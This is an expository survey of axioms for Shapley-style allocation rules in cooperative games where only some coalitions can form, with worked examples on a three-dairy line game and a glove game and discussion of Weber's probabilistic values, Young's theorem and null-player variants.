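# Axioms for Shapley-style allocation rules when only some coalitions can form

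## Games, feasible coalitions and allocation rules

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematical economics that studies how people who earn money together can divide it. Its best-known division rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley derived in 1953 from a short list of axioms, or conditions that a fair division ought to meet. Shapley assumed that any group of participants can form and earn something, but in many real settings some groups cannot form. Two branches of a firm may be able to deal with each other only through head office, and some political parties will never sit in the same cabinet. Since the 1970s, economists and mathematicians have studied which division rules satisfy such axioms when only some groups can form. The axioms usually require each participant's share to be a weighted sum of the changes in earnings that the participant brings by joining groups, but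 they leave some freedom in choosing the weights.

### Games and marginal contributions

A cooperative game with transferable utility (a TU game, or just a game) consists of a finite set N of players, which some papers call agents, and a function v. A coalition is any set of players, and v assigns each coalition S a worth v(S), the largest sum of money its members can secure without help from anyone else. "Transferable" means that the members can split this money among themselves however they like. The empty coalition ∅ has worth 0, and the coalition N of all players is called the grand coalition.

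Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, use a standard small example. Player 1 owns a left glove, and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A pair sells for 1 and a single glove sells for nothing, so {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} have worth 1 and every other coalition has worth 0. When player 1 joins player 2, player 1's marginal contribution to {2} is v({1,2}) − v({2}) = 1. If player 2 joins player 1 instead, the same increase is player 2's marginal contribution. A marginal contribution therefore depends on who is already present, and any rule built on such contributions has to specify how much weight to give each coalition a player could join.

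An allocation rule (called a "value" in many papers) assigns one payoff φᵢ(v) to each player i in every game v on the given set of players. Defining the rule on all these games matters because some of the axioms below compare payoffs in different games.

### Why some coalitions cannot form

Grabisch (2013), in *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs*, gives several reasons why a coalition may be unable to form. The players may belong to a hierarchy that every coalition has to respect. They may be able to cooperate only through a communication graph, a network of links showing who can talk to whom, so that only connected groups can act. Or they may be incompatible, like left-wing and right-wing parties. Hellman and Peretz (2018), in *Values for cooperative games over graphs and games with inadmissible coalitions*, add the cases of a job seeker who shares no language with anyone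 at the firm and a coalition that would cost too much to form.

The feasible family F, also called a "set system" or "admissibility structure", is the collection of coalitions that can form. Here it always contains ∅ and N, and the game assigns a worth only to coalitions in F. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) replaces this yes-or-no division with a graded one, in which a cohesion function makes some coalitions more likely to form than others.

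One example will serve throughout. Three dairies stand along a mountain road in the order 1, 2, 3. Neighbours can run a joint delivery round, but dairies 1 and 3 cannot do so without dairy 2, because the only road between them crosses its yard. Each dairy alone makes no profit. Dairies 1 and 2 together make 6, dairies 2 and 3 together make 12, and all three make 24. This is the line game. Seven of the eight subsets of N are feasible:

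F = {∅, {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {2,3}, N},

with v({1}) = v({2}) = v({3}) = 0, v({1,2}) = 6, v({2,3}) = 12 and v(N) = 24.

An impossible coalition, such as {1,3} on the line, has no worth to recover, unlike a coalition whose worth exists but has not been measured. *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* (Housman, 2001) considers joint projects with so many participants that a separate engineering or accounting study for every coalition would be too expensive. Background knowledge can help to recover the missing worths. In one of the paper's examples, with six players, the assumption that separate coalitions never lose by merging is enough to determine all 35 unknown worths.

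### Artificial worths for impossible coalitions

Hellman and Peretz object to expressing that {1,3} cannot form by giving it an artificial worth of either zero or a large negative number. These are the two obvious choices if one wants to drop the feasible family and apply a rule for unrestricted games.

Assigning a worth of 0 to a coalition that cannot form can distort the allocation. Suppose each dairy brings 10 of its own savings into every coalition it joins. The deliveries are unchanged, so each dairy should end up with 10 more than before. (Two games that differ only in this way, up to a change of monetary unit, are strategically equivalent.) Now let the dairies join in the order 1, 3, 2, which passes through the impossible coalition {1,3}, and credit each with its marginal contribution. Without the savings, and with v({1,3}) = 0, dairies 1, 3 and 2 receive 0, 0 and 24. With the savings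 they should receive 10, 10 and 34, but if v({1,3}) stays at 0, they receive 10, −10 and 54. Dairy 3 loses 20 to dairy 2 only because of the convention that {1,3} is worth 0.

Assigning a huge penalty to impossible coalitions distorts the payoffs more. Hellman and Peretz consider a group of organisations sharing the cost of a communication network in which geography rules out some of the direct links. Somebody might assign each impossible coalition an enormous cost so that it "never forms". If v({1,3}) = −1,000 in the line game, players 1, 3 and 2, joining in that order, receive credits of 0, −1,000 and 1,024. The Shapley value averages such credits over all orders, so part of the penalty reaches the payoffs, and some players face very large charges while others collect very large sums. As the penalty grows, the real profits of 6, 12 and 24 become negligible by comparison. Hellman and Peretz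 therefore leave the worth of an impossible coalition undefined.

Zero is still sometimes the right worth to assign to a coalition. In *Cooperative games with diversity constraints*, Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2024) divide the players into communities and set a minimum number of members that a coalition must include from each. Coalitions that fall short get worth zero, and one of their rules is the Shapley value of the resulting game. They state this assumption explicitly as an axiom that payoffs may depend only on coalitions that meet the requirements. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. Ten states without France have worth zero because they can meet but cannot pass a resolution.

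The objection about savings still applies to this rule in principle. Suppose two players belong to different communities, and a coalition must include both communities. If one player brings 10 and the other brings nothing, each would receive 5. This is harmless for votes, because nobody saves them up, but it would be hard to defend to the dairies.

Some later comparisons need an unrestricted version of the line game, with v({1,3}) = 0. The convention is slightly better justified here than usual, because dairies 1 and 3 earn 0 separately, and Roger Myerson's 1977 method, which adds up the worths of a coalition's connected parts, also gives 0.

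### The coalition digraph

The feasible family determines which coalitions exist and how they can grow. The coalition digraph is a directed graph that represents this growth. Its points, called vertices, are the feasible coalitions. An arrow, called an arc, runs from S to T when T strictly contains S and no other feasible coalition lies between them. The players who join on this arc are those in T but not in S, and the marginal contribution on the arc is v(T) − v(S).

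The coalition digraph of the line has nine arcs.

| From | To | Player who joins | Marginal contribution in the line game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | {1} | 1 | 0 |
| ∅ | {2} | 2 | 0 |
| ∅ | {3} | 3 | 0 |
| {1} | {1,2} | 2 | 6 |
| {2} | {1,2} | 1 | 6 |
| {2} | {2,3} | 3 | 12 |
| {3} | {2,3} | 2 | 12 |
| {1,2} | N | 3 | 18 |
| {2,3} | N | 1 | 12 |

A maximal chain is a directed path from ∅ to N. The line has four, corresponding to the joining orders 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1. If all eight subsets were feasible, there would be twelve arcs and six orders. Excluding {1,3} removes three arcs and the orders 1-3-2 and 3-1-2.

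Every arc in the table adds exactly one player. Grabisch calls a family with this property regular. The connected coalitions of a connected communication graph always have it, but not every family does. *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration* (Algaba, Rémila and Solal, 2024) gives the example {∅, {1}, {2,3}, {1,2,3}}, where players 2 and 3 can only arrive together. The paper's digraph, like the one defined above, has arcs for such group arrivals. Hellman and Peretz draw arcs for single arrivals only, so their digraph for this family has no directed path from ∅ to N.

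With the digraph in place, the central type of rule is easy to write down. A marginalist rule pays each player a fixed weighted sum of that player's marginal contributions:

φᵢ(v) = Σ λᵢ(S,T) · [v(T) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all arcs from S to T on which player i joins. The weights λᵢ(S,T) may depend on the player and the arc but not on v. On the line each player joins on three arcs, so a marginalist rule amounts to a choice of nine numbers. Player 1, for instance, receives 6 times the weight on the arc from {2} to {1,2} plus 12 times the weight on the arc from {2,3} to N.

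### A digraph on the players is something else

"Digraph" also refers to a second object in this literature, the player digraph, in which the vertices are the players and an arc from one player to another expresses authority or precedence. Algaba and van den Brink (2019), in *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies*, compare two ways of deriving the feasible coalitions from such a digraph. Under a permission structure, in the version they study, a player needs the consent of every direct superior, so a coalition is feasible when it contains all direct superiors of its members. Under precedence constraints, a player can enter only after all subordinates have entered, so a coalition is feasible when it contains all direct subordinates of its members.

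With two players and a single arc from 1 to 2, the permission reading gives the family {∅, {1}, {1,2}} and the precedence reading gives {∅, {2}, {1,2}}. The player digraph has two vertices and one arc. The coalition digraph has three vertices and two arcs, and its middle vertex is {1} under the permission reading and {2} under the precedence reading. A player digraph therefore determines a feasible family only together with a convention for reading it. No player digraph produces the line game under either reading, because both readings make the union of two feasible coalitions feasible, whereas in the line game {1} and {3} are feasible and {1,3} is not.

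### Four axioms

Linearity concerns combinations of games. For any games v and w on the same feasible family, any numbers a and b, and every player i,

φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w).

Housman explains linearity by comparing multiplying a game by a positive number to restating it in another currency, and adding two games to handling a town's waste collection and sewage treatment as one problem. A player's fair share should not depend on the currency or on whether the two problems are combined. The second comparison assumes that the two services do not affect each other's costs, since otherwise the joint worth is not the sum of the separate worths. Additivity is the special case of linearity in which both multipliers equal 1. Housman considers the step from additivity to linearity, which is meant to exclude wildly discontinuous rules, fairly innocuous.

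Linearity is useful because a linear rule's payoffs in the indicator games determine its payoffs in every game. The indicator game of a feasible coalition T has worth 1 at T and 0 at every other coalition, and any game v is the sum of these indicator games, each multiplied by v(T). The unanimity games can be used instead. The unanimity game of T has worth 1 at every feasible coalition that contains T and 0 at the rest.

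The null-player axiom requires φᵢ(v) = 0 whenever player i is null in v, meaning that v(T) = v(S) for every arc from S to T on which i joins. Housman calls the same idea "subsidy freedom". For precedence constraints, Algaba and van den Brink count only joinings that occur in some complete admissible order of the players. This restriction makes no difference on the line, because each of the nine arcs lies on at least one of the four maximal chains.

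Efficiency means that the payoffs to all players sum to the worth of the grand coalition, Σφᵢ(v) = v(N).

Symmetry requires that payoffs not depend on how the players are labelled. A relabelling π of the players preserves the feasible family if it maps feasible coalitions to feasible coalitions. For every such π, symmetry requires φ_π(i)(πv) = φᵢ(v), where the relabelled game πv is given by (πv)(S) = v(π⁻¹(S)). When all coalitions are feasible, every relabelling preserves the family. On the line, only the identity and the swap of players 1 and 3 do, because a relabelling must map the only missing coalition, {1,3}, to itself and therefore leave player 2 in place. Symmetry therefore does not restrict how player 2's payoff compares with those of the other two. Swapping players 1 and 3 in the line game produces a different game, in which {1,2} earns 12 and {2,3} earns 6. Symmetry requires player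 1's payoff in one game to equal player 3's payoff in the other, but it does not require the two players to receive equal payoffs within the line game.

### Null players on a restricted family

Removing coalitions weakens symmetry but strengthens the null-player axiom. Players then have fewer arcs on which they could make a difference, so more of them count as null and the axiom sets more payoffs to zero.

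In the unanimity game of N on the line, the three players earn 1 together and every smaller coalition earns nothing. Player 2 can join ∅, {1} or {3}. None of these steps forms N or changes the worth, so player 2 is null. Player 1 can complete N by joining {2,3}, and player 3 can complete it by joining {1,2}. The coalition {1,3} cannot form, but if it could, player 2 would not be null, because joining it would complete N.

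This is uncomfortable because player 2 connects players 1 and 3. Hellman and Peretz find the same problem on a star, a graph whose only links join one central player to each of the others. In simple majority voting with at least three outer players, the centre receives nothing because it has to enter first or second, too early to turn a minority into a majority. Yet one might expect a central player such as a market maker or a distribution hub to do well. They explain that what a player adds by joining a coalition no longer matches what the coalition would lose if the player left, as it does in an unrestricted game. On the line, player 2's departure from N would leave {1,3}, and the coalition digraph has no arc on which to record that loss. No choice of weights in a marginalist rule can fix this. Giving player 2 a share of the unanimity game requires changing the null-player axiom or describing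 the restriction on cooperation differently.

A restriction can also benefit the player who causes it. Stern and Tettenhorst return to the glove game and suppose that player 1, who owns the only left glove, refuses to be the first to join, so {1} is no longer feasible. Players 2 and 3 had made a difference only by joining {1}, so both are now null players. By efficiency, player 1 receives the whole worth of 1, compared with 2/3 under the Shapley value of the unrestricted game.

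## Shapley to Weber, 1953 to 1988: what each axiom contributes to the formula

Shapley proved in 1953 that his axioms allow only one division in each game, such as the one that gives 2/3 to the owner of the left glove when every coalition can form. He split a game into very simple games, used all the axioms together to determine the division in each, and added up the results. In the 1970s Pradeep Dubey and Robert Weber began to impose the axioms one at a time and work out which rules remained possible after each. Shapley's proof is shorter, but the step-by-step version shows which axiom produces which part of the formula and adapts more easily to families with missing coalitions. Both proofs assume that every coalition is feasible.

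### Shapley's three axioms

In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) asked what the prospect of having to play a game is worth to a player. He argued that without an answer, game theory could handle only simple situations in which no game depends on another. He assumed that utility is objective and transferable and that the worths of the coalitions describe a game adequately.

Shapley's three axioms are symmetry, additivity and the carrier axiom. A carrier of a game v is a set C of players such that v(S) = v(S∩C) for every coalition S, so players outside C never change the worth of a coalition. The carrier axiom requires that, for every carrier C, the payoffs of the players in C add up to v(C).

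The carrier axiom implies both efficiency and the null-player axiom. The set N is always a carrier, so the payoffs of all players add up to v(N). If player i is null, then N∖{i}, the set of everyone except i, is also a carrier and has the same worth as N. The other players' payoffs therefore add up to v(N), and nothing remains for i. Conversely, efficiency and the null-player axiom together imply the carrier axiom, because everyone outside a carrier is null. Modern authors usually state the two conditions separately, which makes it possible to drop one and keep the other. For example, *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) states Shapley's theorem with four axioms: efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the null-player axiom.

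### The proof through unanimity games

In the game c·u_T, the unanimity game of a coalition T scaled by c, every coalition containing T is worth c and every other coalition is worth 0. Players outside T are null, so they receive 0. Exchanging two members of T doesn't change the game, so symmetry gives all members of T the same payoff. Efficiency requires these payoffs to sum to c, so each member receives c/|T|, where |T| is the number of players in T.

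Every game is a sum of such games in exactly one way:

v = Σ h_T · u_T, summed over all non-empty coalitions T.

The number h_T is the Harsanyi dividend of T, after John Harsanyi, who introduced the idea in 1959. It is the part of T's worth that smaller coalitions do not account for. To find it, subtract from v(T) the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside T. As Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, recounts, Harsanyi showed that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally within its coalition. Additivity yields the same result from the axioms:

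φᵢ(v) = Σ h_T / |T|, summed over the coalitions T that contain i.

Additivity is enough at this point, without full linearity, because the argument about c·u_T covers every multiple c directly.

In the line game with v({1,3}) = 0, the dividends of {1,2} and {2,3} are 6 and 12, and the dividend of N is 24 − 6 − 12 = 6. All other dividends are 0. Players 1 and 2 split their 6 equally, players 2 and 3 split their 12 equally, and all three split the dividend of N equally. Player 1 receives 3 + 2 = 5, player 2 receives 3 + 6 + 2 = 11, and player 3 receives 6 + 2 = 8.

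Dividends can be negative. In the glove game, {1,2} and {1,3} each have dividend 1. The third player adds nothing once there is a pair to sell, so N is also worth 1 and its dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The owner of the left glove gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the others get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

So far this proves only that at most one rule satisfies the axioms. To show that one exists, let the players join in some order and credit each with the marginal contribution made on joining. For any fixed order, the credits add up to v(N), a null player gets nothing, and the credits in a sum of games are the sums of the credits. Averaging over all orders preserves these properties and adds symmetry. For the line game the six orders give:

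| Joining order | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 1-3-2 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 2-1-3 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| 2-3-1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3-1-2 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 3-2-1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 11 | 8 |

Most of player 2's 11 comes from the orders 1-3-2 and 3-1-2, in which {1,3} forms before player 2 joins. These orders contribute 48 of the 66 in its column. Neither order is possible on the actual road, so (5, 11, 8) is a benchmark for the dairies but does not settle their problem.

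The usual formula comes from counting orders. If T is a coalition of s players without i, then i joins exactly T in s!(n−s−1)! of the n! orders, since the members of T can arrive in any order and so can the players after i. Hence

φᵢ(v) = Σ [s!(n−s−1)!/n!] · [v(T∪{i}) − v(T)], summed over all coalitions T without i.

### From linearity to marginal contributions

In this formula a player's payoff is a weighted sum of the player's own marginal contributions. No such sum appears in the axioms, and Shapley's proof gives little indication of where it comes from. Dubey and Weber (1977) began to explain this in a Yale discussion paper, *Probabilistic Values for Games*, and Weber (1988), in a paper with the same title, traced how each axiom narrows the set of possible rules. He had a practical reason to care about the intermediate stages. A rule for dividing money fairly should be efficient, but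 a player may also want to estimate what a game is worth to him personally, perhaps with private information, and several such estimates need not add up to v(N).

Start with linearity alone. Since every game is a weighted sum of indicator games, a linear rule has the form

φᵢ(v) = Σ pᵢ(T) · v(T), summed over all non-empty coalitions T,

where pᵢ(T) is player i's payoff in the indicator game of T. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, list this among the well-known facts about linear rules. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions and n players, so choosing a linear rule means choosing n(2ⁿ − 1) numbers, as Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, counts them. For three players that is 21. The numbers need not have anything to do with marginal contributions. Equal division, which pays everyone v(N)/n,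 is linear, with pᵢ(N) = 1/n and every other weight 0.

The null-player axiom brings in marginal contributions. Let T be a non-empty coalition without i, and add the indicator game of T to the indicator game of T∪{i}. The sum has worth 1 at T and at T∪{i} and worth 0 everywhere else. Player i is null in it: joining T leaves the worth at 1, and joining any other coalition leaves it at 0. The axiom sets i's payoff to zero, and by linearity that payoff is pᵢ(T) + pᵢ(T∪{i}). The two weights therefore cancel. Write λᵢ(T) for pᵢ(T∪{i}), so that pᵢ(T) = −λᵢ(T). The two terms in i's payoff combine into

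λᵢ(T) · [v(T∪{i}) − v(T)].

When T is empty, nothing needs to cancel, because v(∅) = 0 makes pᵢ({i})·v({i}) a multiple of a marginal contribution. Every linear rule that satisfies the null-player axiom is therefore a marginalist rule. With three players, player 1's seven weights must satisfy three conditions, one each for {2}, {3} and {2,3}, which leaves four free weights per player and 12 in total. The argument relies on players joining one at a time, so it must be modified for a family of coalitions that forces several players to join together.

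Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, proved a similar result for voting games, where a coalition either wins (worth 1) or loses (worth 0) and a winning coalition keeps winning when it gains members. The test game above is not a voting game, because its worth falls back to 0 when more players join T∪{i}. Weber instead used the unanimity games of coalitions without i, starting with the largest coalition, N∖{i}. Its unanimity game has worth 1 only at N∖{i} and N, and i is null in it, so the weights on those two coalitions sum to zero. In the unanimity game of a smaller coalition T, player i's payoff is a sum of such pairs of weights, one for T and the rest for larger coalitions. The pairs for larger coalitions have already been shown to sum to zero, so the pair for T must too.

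### Probabilities, flows and orders

So far the weights can have any size and sign. Two further conditions turn them into probabilities. The first is the dummy axiom. Player i is a dummy if he adds v({i}) to every coalition he joins, and the axiom requires that he receive v({i}). (Some papers use "dummy" to mean a null player, which here is a dummy with v({i}) = 0.) In the unanimity game of {i}, player i adds 1 to every coalition he joins, so the dummy axiom makes his weights sum to 1.

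Monotonicity requires that no player receive a negative payoff in a game where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. To isolate the weight λᵢ(T), take the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains T and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. Player i's only non-zero marginal contribution is 1, from joining T, so his payoff is λᵢ(T), and monotonicity makes it non-negative.

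Rules that satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom and monotonicity are probabilistic values. In Weber's interpretation, a coalition grows by adding members and at some point invites player i to join. The weight λᵢ(T) is i's own estimate of the probability that the coalition is T when it invites him, and his payoff is his expected marginal contribution. These three axioms do not relate one player's estimates to another's.

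Efficiency supplies the connection. Apply it to the indicator game of a coalition T smaller than N, where the payoffs must sum to 0. A member i of T earns λᵢ(T∖{i}), because his joining completes T. A player j outside T gets −λⱼ(T), because his joining takes the worth from 1 back to 0. So the weights on the arcs into T must have the same sum as the weights on the arcs out of T. For T = {1,2} in a three-player game this reads

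λ₁({2}) + λ₂({1}) = λ₃({1,2}).

For T = N, the weights on the arcs into N must sum to 1. Dehez gives these equations as Weber's condition for efficiency. On the coalition digraph, the weights form a unit flow, meaning that inflow equals outflow at every coalition except ∅ and N, and a total of 1 flows from ∅ to N. With three players, there are seven such equations, one for each non-empty coalition, and they reduce the number of free weights from 12 to 5.

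Efficiency also makes the dummy axiom redundant. All the flow starts at ∅, which does not contain i, and ends at N, which does. It can move from coalitions without i to coalitions with i only along arcs where i joins, so the weights on those arcs sum to 1.

Adding monotonicity makes the flow non-negative, so it describes a random order in which players join, starting from ∅. When the current coalition is T, player j joins next with probability λⱼ(T) divided by the total weight on arcs leaving T. The probability of passing along any arc then equals its weight, so the rule gives each player their expected marginal contribution over random orders. Conversely, any probability distribution over orders produces a non-negative unit flow. Weber's theorem is that the efficient probabilistic values are exactly these random-order values.

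With three players, the middle step of an order determines the whole order, so each flow comes from exactly one distribution over the six orders. With four players, a distribution over the 24 orders has 23 free parameters but a flow has only 17, so different distributions often give the same rule.

Random-order values can still differ widely. In the line game with v({1,3}) = 0, player 2 gets nothing if all the probability is on the order 2-1-3, and the full 24 if it is all on 1-3-2.

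Symmetry removes the remaining freedom. All coalitions of the same size are now alike, so a weight can depend only on the number s of players already present. Write it λ(s). A coalition of size s has s arcs coming in and n − s going out, so the balance condition becomes

s · λ(s−1) = (n−s) · λ(s),

and because n arcs leave ∅ with a total weight of 1, λ(0) = 1/n. For three players this gives 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for joining zero, one and two others. In general it gives λ(s) = s!(n−s−1)!/n!, the same weights as before.

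| Axioms imposed | Free parameters, n players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | n(2ⁿ − 1) | 21 | 10,230 |
| and null-player axiom | n·2ⁿ⁻¹ | 12 | 5,120 |
| and efficiency | n·2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1 | 5 | 4,097 |
| and symmetry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Monotonicity is not in the table because it only restricts signs, and the formula that symmetry produces has positive weights anyway. For ten players, symmetry eliminates 4,097 parameters and efficiency only 1,023. Symmetry is also the axiom that becomes weaker when some coalitions cannot form, which is the main reason uniqueness is harder to obtain in that case.

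### Rules without symmetry or efficiency

*Variations on the Shapley value* (Monderer and Samet, 2002) surveys the rules that result from changing Shapley's axioms or the class of games. The best-known asymmetric ones are the weighted Shapley values, which Dehez traces to Shapley's work of 1953. Each player has a positive weight wᵢ, meant to reflect something that the game leaves out, such as bargaining ability. The members of a coalition divide its dividend in proportion to their weights. If dairy 2 has weight 2 and its neighbours have weight 1, the payoffs in the line game are (3.5, 15, 5.5). Weighted Shapley values are random-order values in which the order is generated from back to front. The last player is i with probability wᵢ divided by the total weight, and the same procedure on the remaining players selects the next to last. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so for three players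 this family uses two of the five parameters that efficiency leaves open.

A larger weight can lower a player's payoff. Guillermo Owen noticed this in 1968, and Dehez calls it embarrassing for anyone who reads the weights as bargaining ability. In the glove game, raising player 2's weight from 1 to 4 while the others keep weight 1 lowers player 2's payoff from 1/6 to 2/15. Its share of the dividend of {1,2} rises to 4/5, but its share of the negative dividend of N also rises, to 4/6. In terms of random orders, a heavier player tends to arrive later, and player 2 adds value only when it arrives after player 1 and before player 3, who owns the other right glove.

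The Banzhaf value drops the efficiency axiom. It assigns each player the unweighted average of their marginal contributions to all the coalitions they could join, so with three players every weight is 1/4. In the line game it assigns (4.5, 10.5, 7.5), which sums to 22.5 and leaves 1.5 undistributed.

Its main use is in measuring voting power. American courts had to judge local legislatures in which members cast different numbers of votes, and population shares can be a poor measure of influence. Weber gives the example of three districts with 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the population, whose members cast votes in those proportions and need 51 per cent of the vote to win. Any two members can win together, so all three have equal power.

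Weber objects that the Banzhaf value rests on incompatible beliefs. Suppose each player imagines the others arriving at random times, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If he thinks his own arrival time is random in the same way, his expected marginal contribution is his Shapley value. If he is certain that he will arrive at time 1/2, every other player is present with probability 1/2, and his expected marginal contribution is his Banzhaf value. Every player then believes that only he is certain to arrive at time 1/2. Weber finds that, among all symmetric probabilistic values that apply consistently to games of every finite size, only the Shapley value gives payoffs that always sum to 1 in voting games.

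Users of the Banzhaf value commonly rescale it so that the shares do sum to 1, but this can have odd consequences. Suppose there are three large voters with weights 40, 30 and 20, a crowd of tiny voters who hold 10 between them, and a quota of 55. In the Banzhaf calculation, about half of the crowd joins any coalition and brings 5 votes, exactly what the voters with 30 and 20 need to win together. Each tiny voter therefore has an unusually good chance of being decisive. With k tiny voters, that chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k, so the sum over the crowd grows without limit as k increases, and rescaling drives the large voters' shares to 0. If the voter with 30 gives up a sliver of weight, the near-tie disappears and the large voters' shares become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 by Weber's limit theorem, so losing weight raises that voter's share from 0 to 1/5.

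### The dispute over additivity

People can recognise efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom as conditions of fairness whether or not they accept them. Additivity is harder to defend. Housman's example of two municipal services requires that neither service affect the other's costs. Even then, a critic can reply that players are in a different position when they negotiate over both services together than when they negotiate over each separately.

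If additivity is dropped without being replaced, the remaining axioms allow some unattractive rules. One such rule pays null players zero and divides v(N) equally among everyone else. It is efficient and symmetric, and it agrees with the Shapley value on every multiple of a unanimity game. In the line game it pays (8, 8, 8). A fourth dairy that contributed nothing to any coalition would receive 0, but if it added one cent to the worth of one coalition, it would no longer be null and would receive a quarter of the total.

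Additivity doesn't apply directly to voting games, where every coalition has worth 0 or 1, because a coalition that wins in both of two games would have worth 2 in their sum. Weber describes one replacement, which combines two voting games in two ways. In the first combination, a coalition wins if it wins in either game, and in the second, it wins only if it wins in both. A player's payoffs in the two combinations must have the same sum as his payoffs in the two original games. This condition may be easier to accept than adding games, though it is still more about arithmetic than fairness.

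A better reply to the critics does not use sums of games. Young presented it in a 1982 working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, and published the theorem in a journal in 1985. The key axiom is strong monotonicity: if every marginal contribution of player i is at least as large in game v as in game w, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). The theorem states that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

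Strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency together imply the null-player axiom. If player i's marginal contributions are identical in games v and w, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so i receives the same payoff in both games. In the zero game, where every coalition has worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give every player 0. A null player in any game has the same marginal contributions as in the zero game, so he also receives 0.

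The rest of the proof removes dividends one by one. The line game is 6u₁₂ + 12u₂₃ + 6u_N, where the subscripts list the members of each coalition. Player 1 does not belong to {2,3}, so removing 12u₂₃ does not change his marginal contributions or his payoff. The remaining game, 6u₁₂ + 6u_N, is worth 12. Player 3 gets 2 in it, because removing 6u₁₂ does not affect him and each player gets 2 in 6u_N. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so they split the other 10 equally and player 1 gets 5. For player 3, the same steps start from 12u₂₃ + 6u_N, which is worth 18. Player 1 gets 2 in that game and players 2 and 3 get 8 each, so player 3 gets 8 in the line game. By efficiency, player 2 gets the remaining 11. In general, a player who is missing from some coalition with a non-zero dividend has the same payoff as in a game with fewer dividends. The players who belong to all such coalitions are interchangeable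 and share what is left equally.

Young's theorem is a strong answer to anyone who objects only to additivity. Its strong monotonicity axiom has a clear meaning when circumstances change. In cost sharing, for example, a division of a firm that becomes more productive in every combination should not end up worse off. But the axiom also requires a player's payoff to depend only on his own marginal contributions. Equal division violates this requirement, because a null player's payoff rises whenever the others produce more. The theorem doesn't answer someone who objects to giving null players zero, because its axioms already imply that result.

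### Paying players who contribute nothing

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues take that objection seriously. They point out that the null-player axiom, applied literally, would justify excluding unemployed people from national income or social security. The axiom allows no other grounds for a claim, such as need or simple membership of the group.

Giving up the axiom completely leaves a manageable family. Funaki and colleagues prove that every efficient, linear and symmetric rule is the Shapley value of an altered game, in which the worth of each coalition of size s is multiplied by a fixed number σ(s), with σ(n) = 1. For three players the rule has two free parameters, σ(1) and σ(2). In the line game only σ(2) matters, because single players earn nothing, and the payoffs are

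(8 − 3σ(2), 8 + 3σ(2), 8).

Setting σ(2) = 1 gives the Shapley value, and σ(2) = 0 gives equal division. The solidarity value, which Andrzej Nowak and Tadeusz Radzik introduced in 1994, replaces a player's marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members. It corresponds to σ(2) = 1/3 here and gives the allocation (7, 9, 8).

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues look for a condition between the null-player axiom and nothing at all. Suppose that player i is null in two games w and u, and that w(N) = u(N). Their axiom, null player neutrality, requires that adding w to any game v change i's payoff by the same amount as adding u. A null player may benefit from what others produce, but only the total can matter, and the way in which smaller coalitions contribute to it cannot. With at least three players, the rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity,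 symmetry and this axiom are exactly

α · (equal division) + (1 − α) · (Shapley value), for any real number α.

The proof again uses unanimity games. Neutrality, together with linearity and symmetry, implies that every player outside T receives the same amount c in u_T, whichever coalition T is. Efficiency and symmetry then determine what the members of T receive, and α equals n times c. In Funaki and colleagues' notation, the multiplier σ(s) must equal 1 − α for every coalition smaller than N. This leaves α as the one free parameter, whereas the original null-player axiom would have left none.

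Feys derives the same mixtures from an axiom that gives a null player ε·v(N)/n. For each ε, exactly one efficient, linear and symmetric rule satisfies this axiom, namely the mixture with α = ε. The axiom is more transparent than neutrality but assumes more, because it fixes in advance how much a null player receives. Feys also measures how closely other rules follow this pattern, using the share of a rule's squared deviation from the Shapley value that lies in the direction of equal division. With four players, this share is 99.6 per cent for the solidarity value and about 38 per cent for equal surplus division, which gives each player his own worth plus an equal share of the surplus.

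Neutrality alone permits strange values of α. With α = −1, the dairies receive (2, 14, 8), and a null player in a three-player game worth 24 would have to pay 8 to the others. Van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2011) had earlier confined α to the range from 0 to 1 by using a weaker form of Young's axiom, under which a player's payoff must not fall if his marginal contributions and the worth of the grand coalition all stay the same or rise. A negative α violates this axiom because null players lose when the total grows, and an α above 1 does so because players lose by contributing more.

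## Partitions and communication graphs, from 1974

The earliest models of restricted cooperation start from facts about the players, such as who belongs to which group or who can talk to whom. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze together, and Guillermo Owen and Roger Myerson separately, turned such facts into one or more ordinary games and applied the Shapley value to them. This method always produces a definite answer, but it can credit a player with joining a coalition that cannot form, so Myerson's rule conflicts with the null-player axiom of the coalition digraph.

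### Groups that keep to themselves

A coalition structure is a partition of the players into groups, often called unions. Aumann and Drèze (1974), in *Cooperative games with coalition structures*, studied how solution concepts designed for the grand coalition change once the players have formed such groups. They covered the Shapley value, the core and four other concepts, and related each solution for a partition to the same solution on a suitable game within each group. For the Shapley value, each group divides its own worth among its members by the Shapley value of the game restricted to them.

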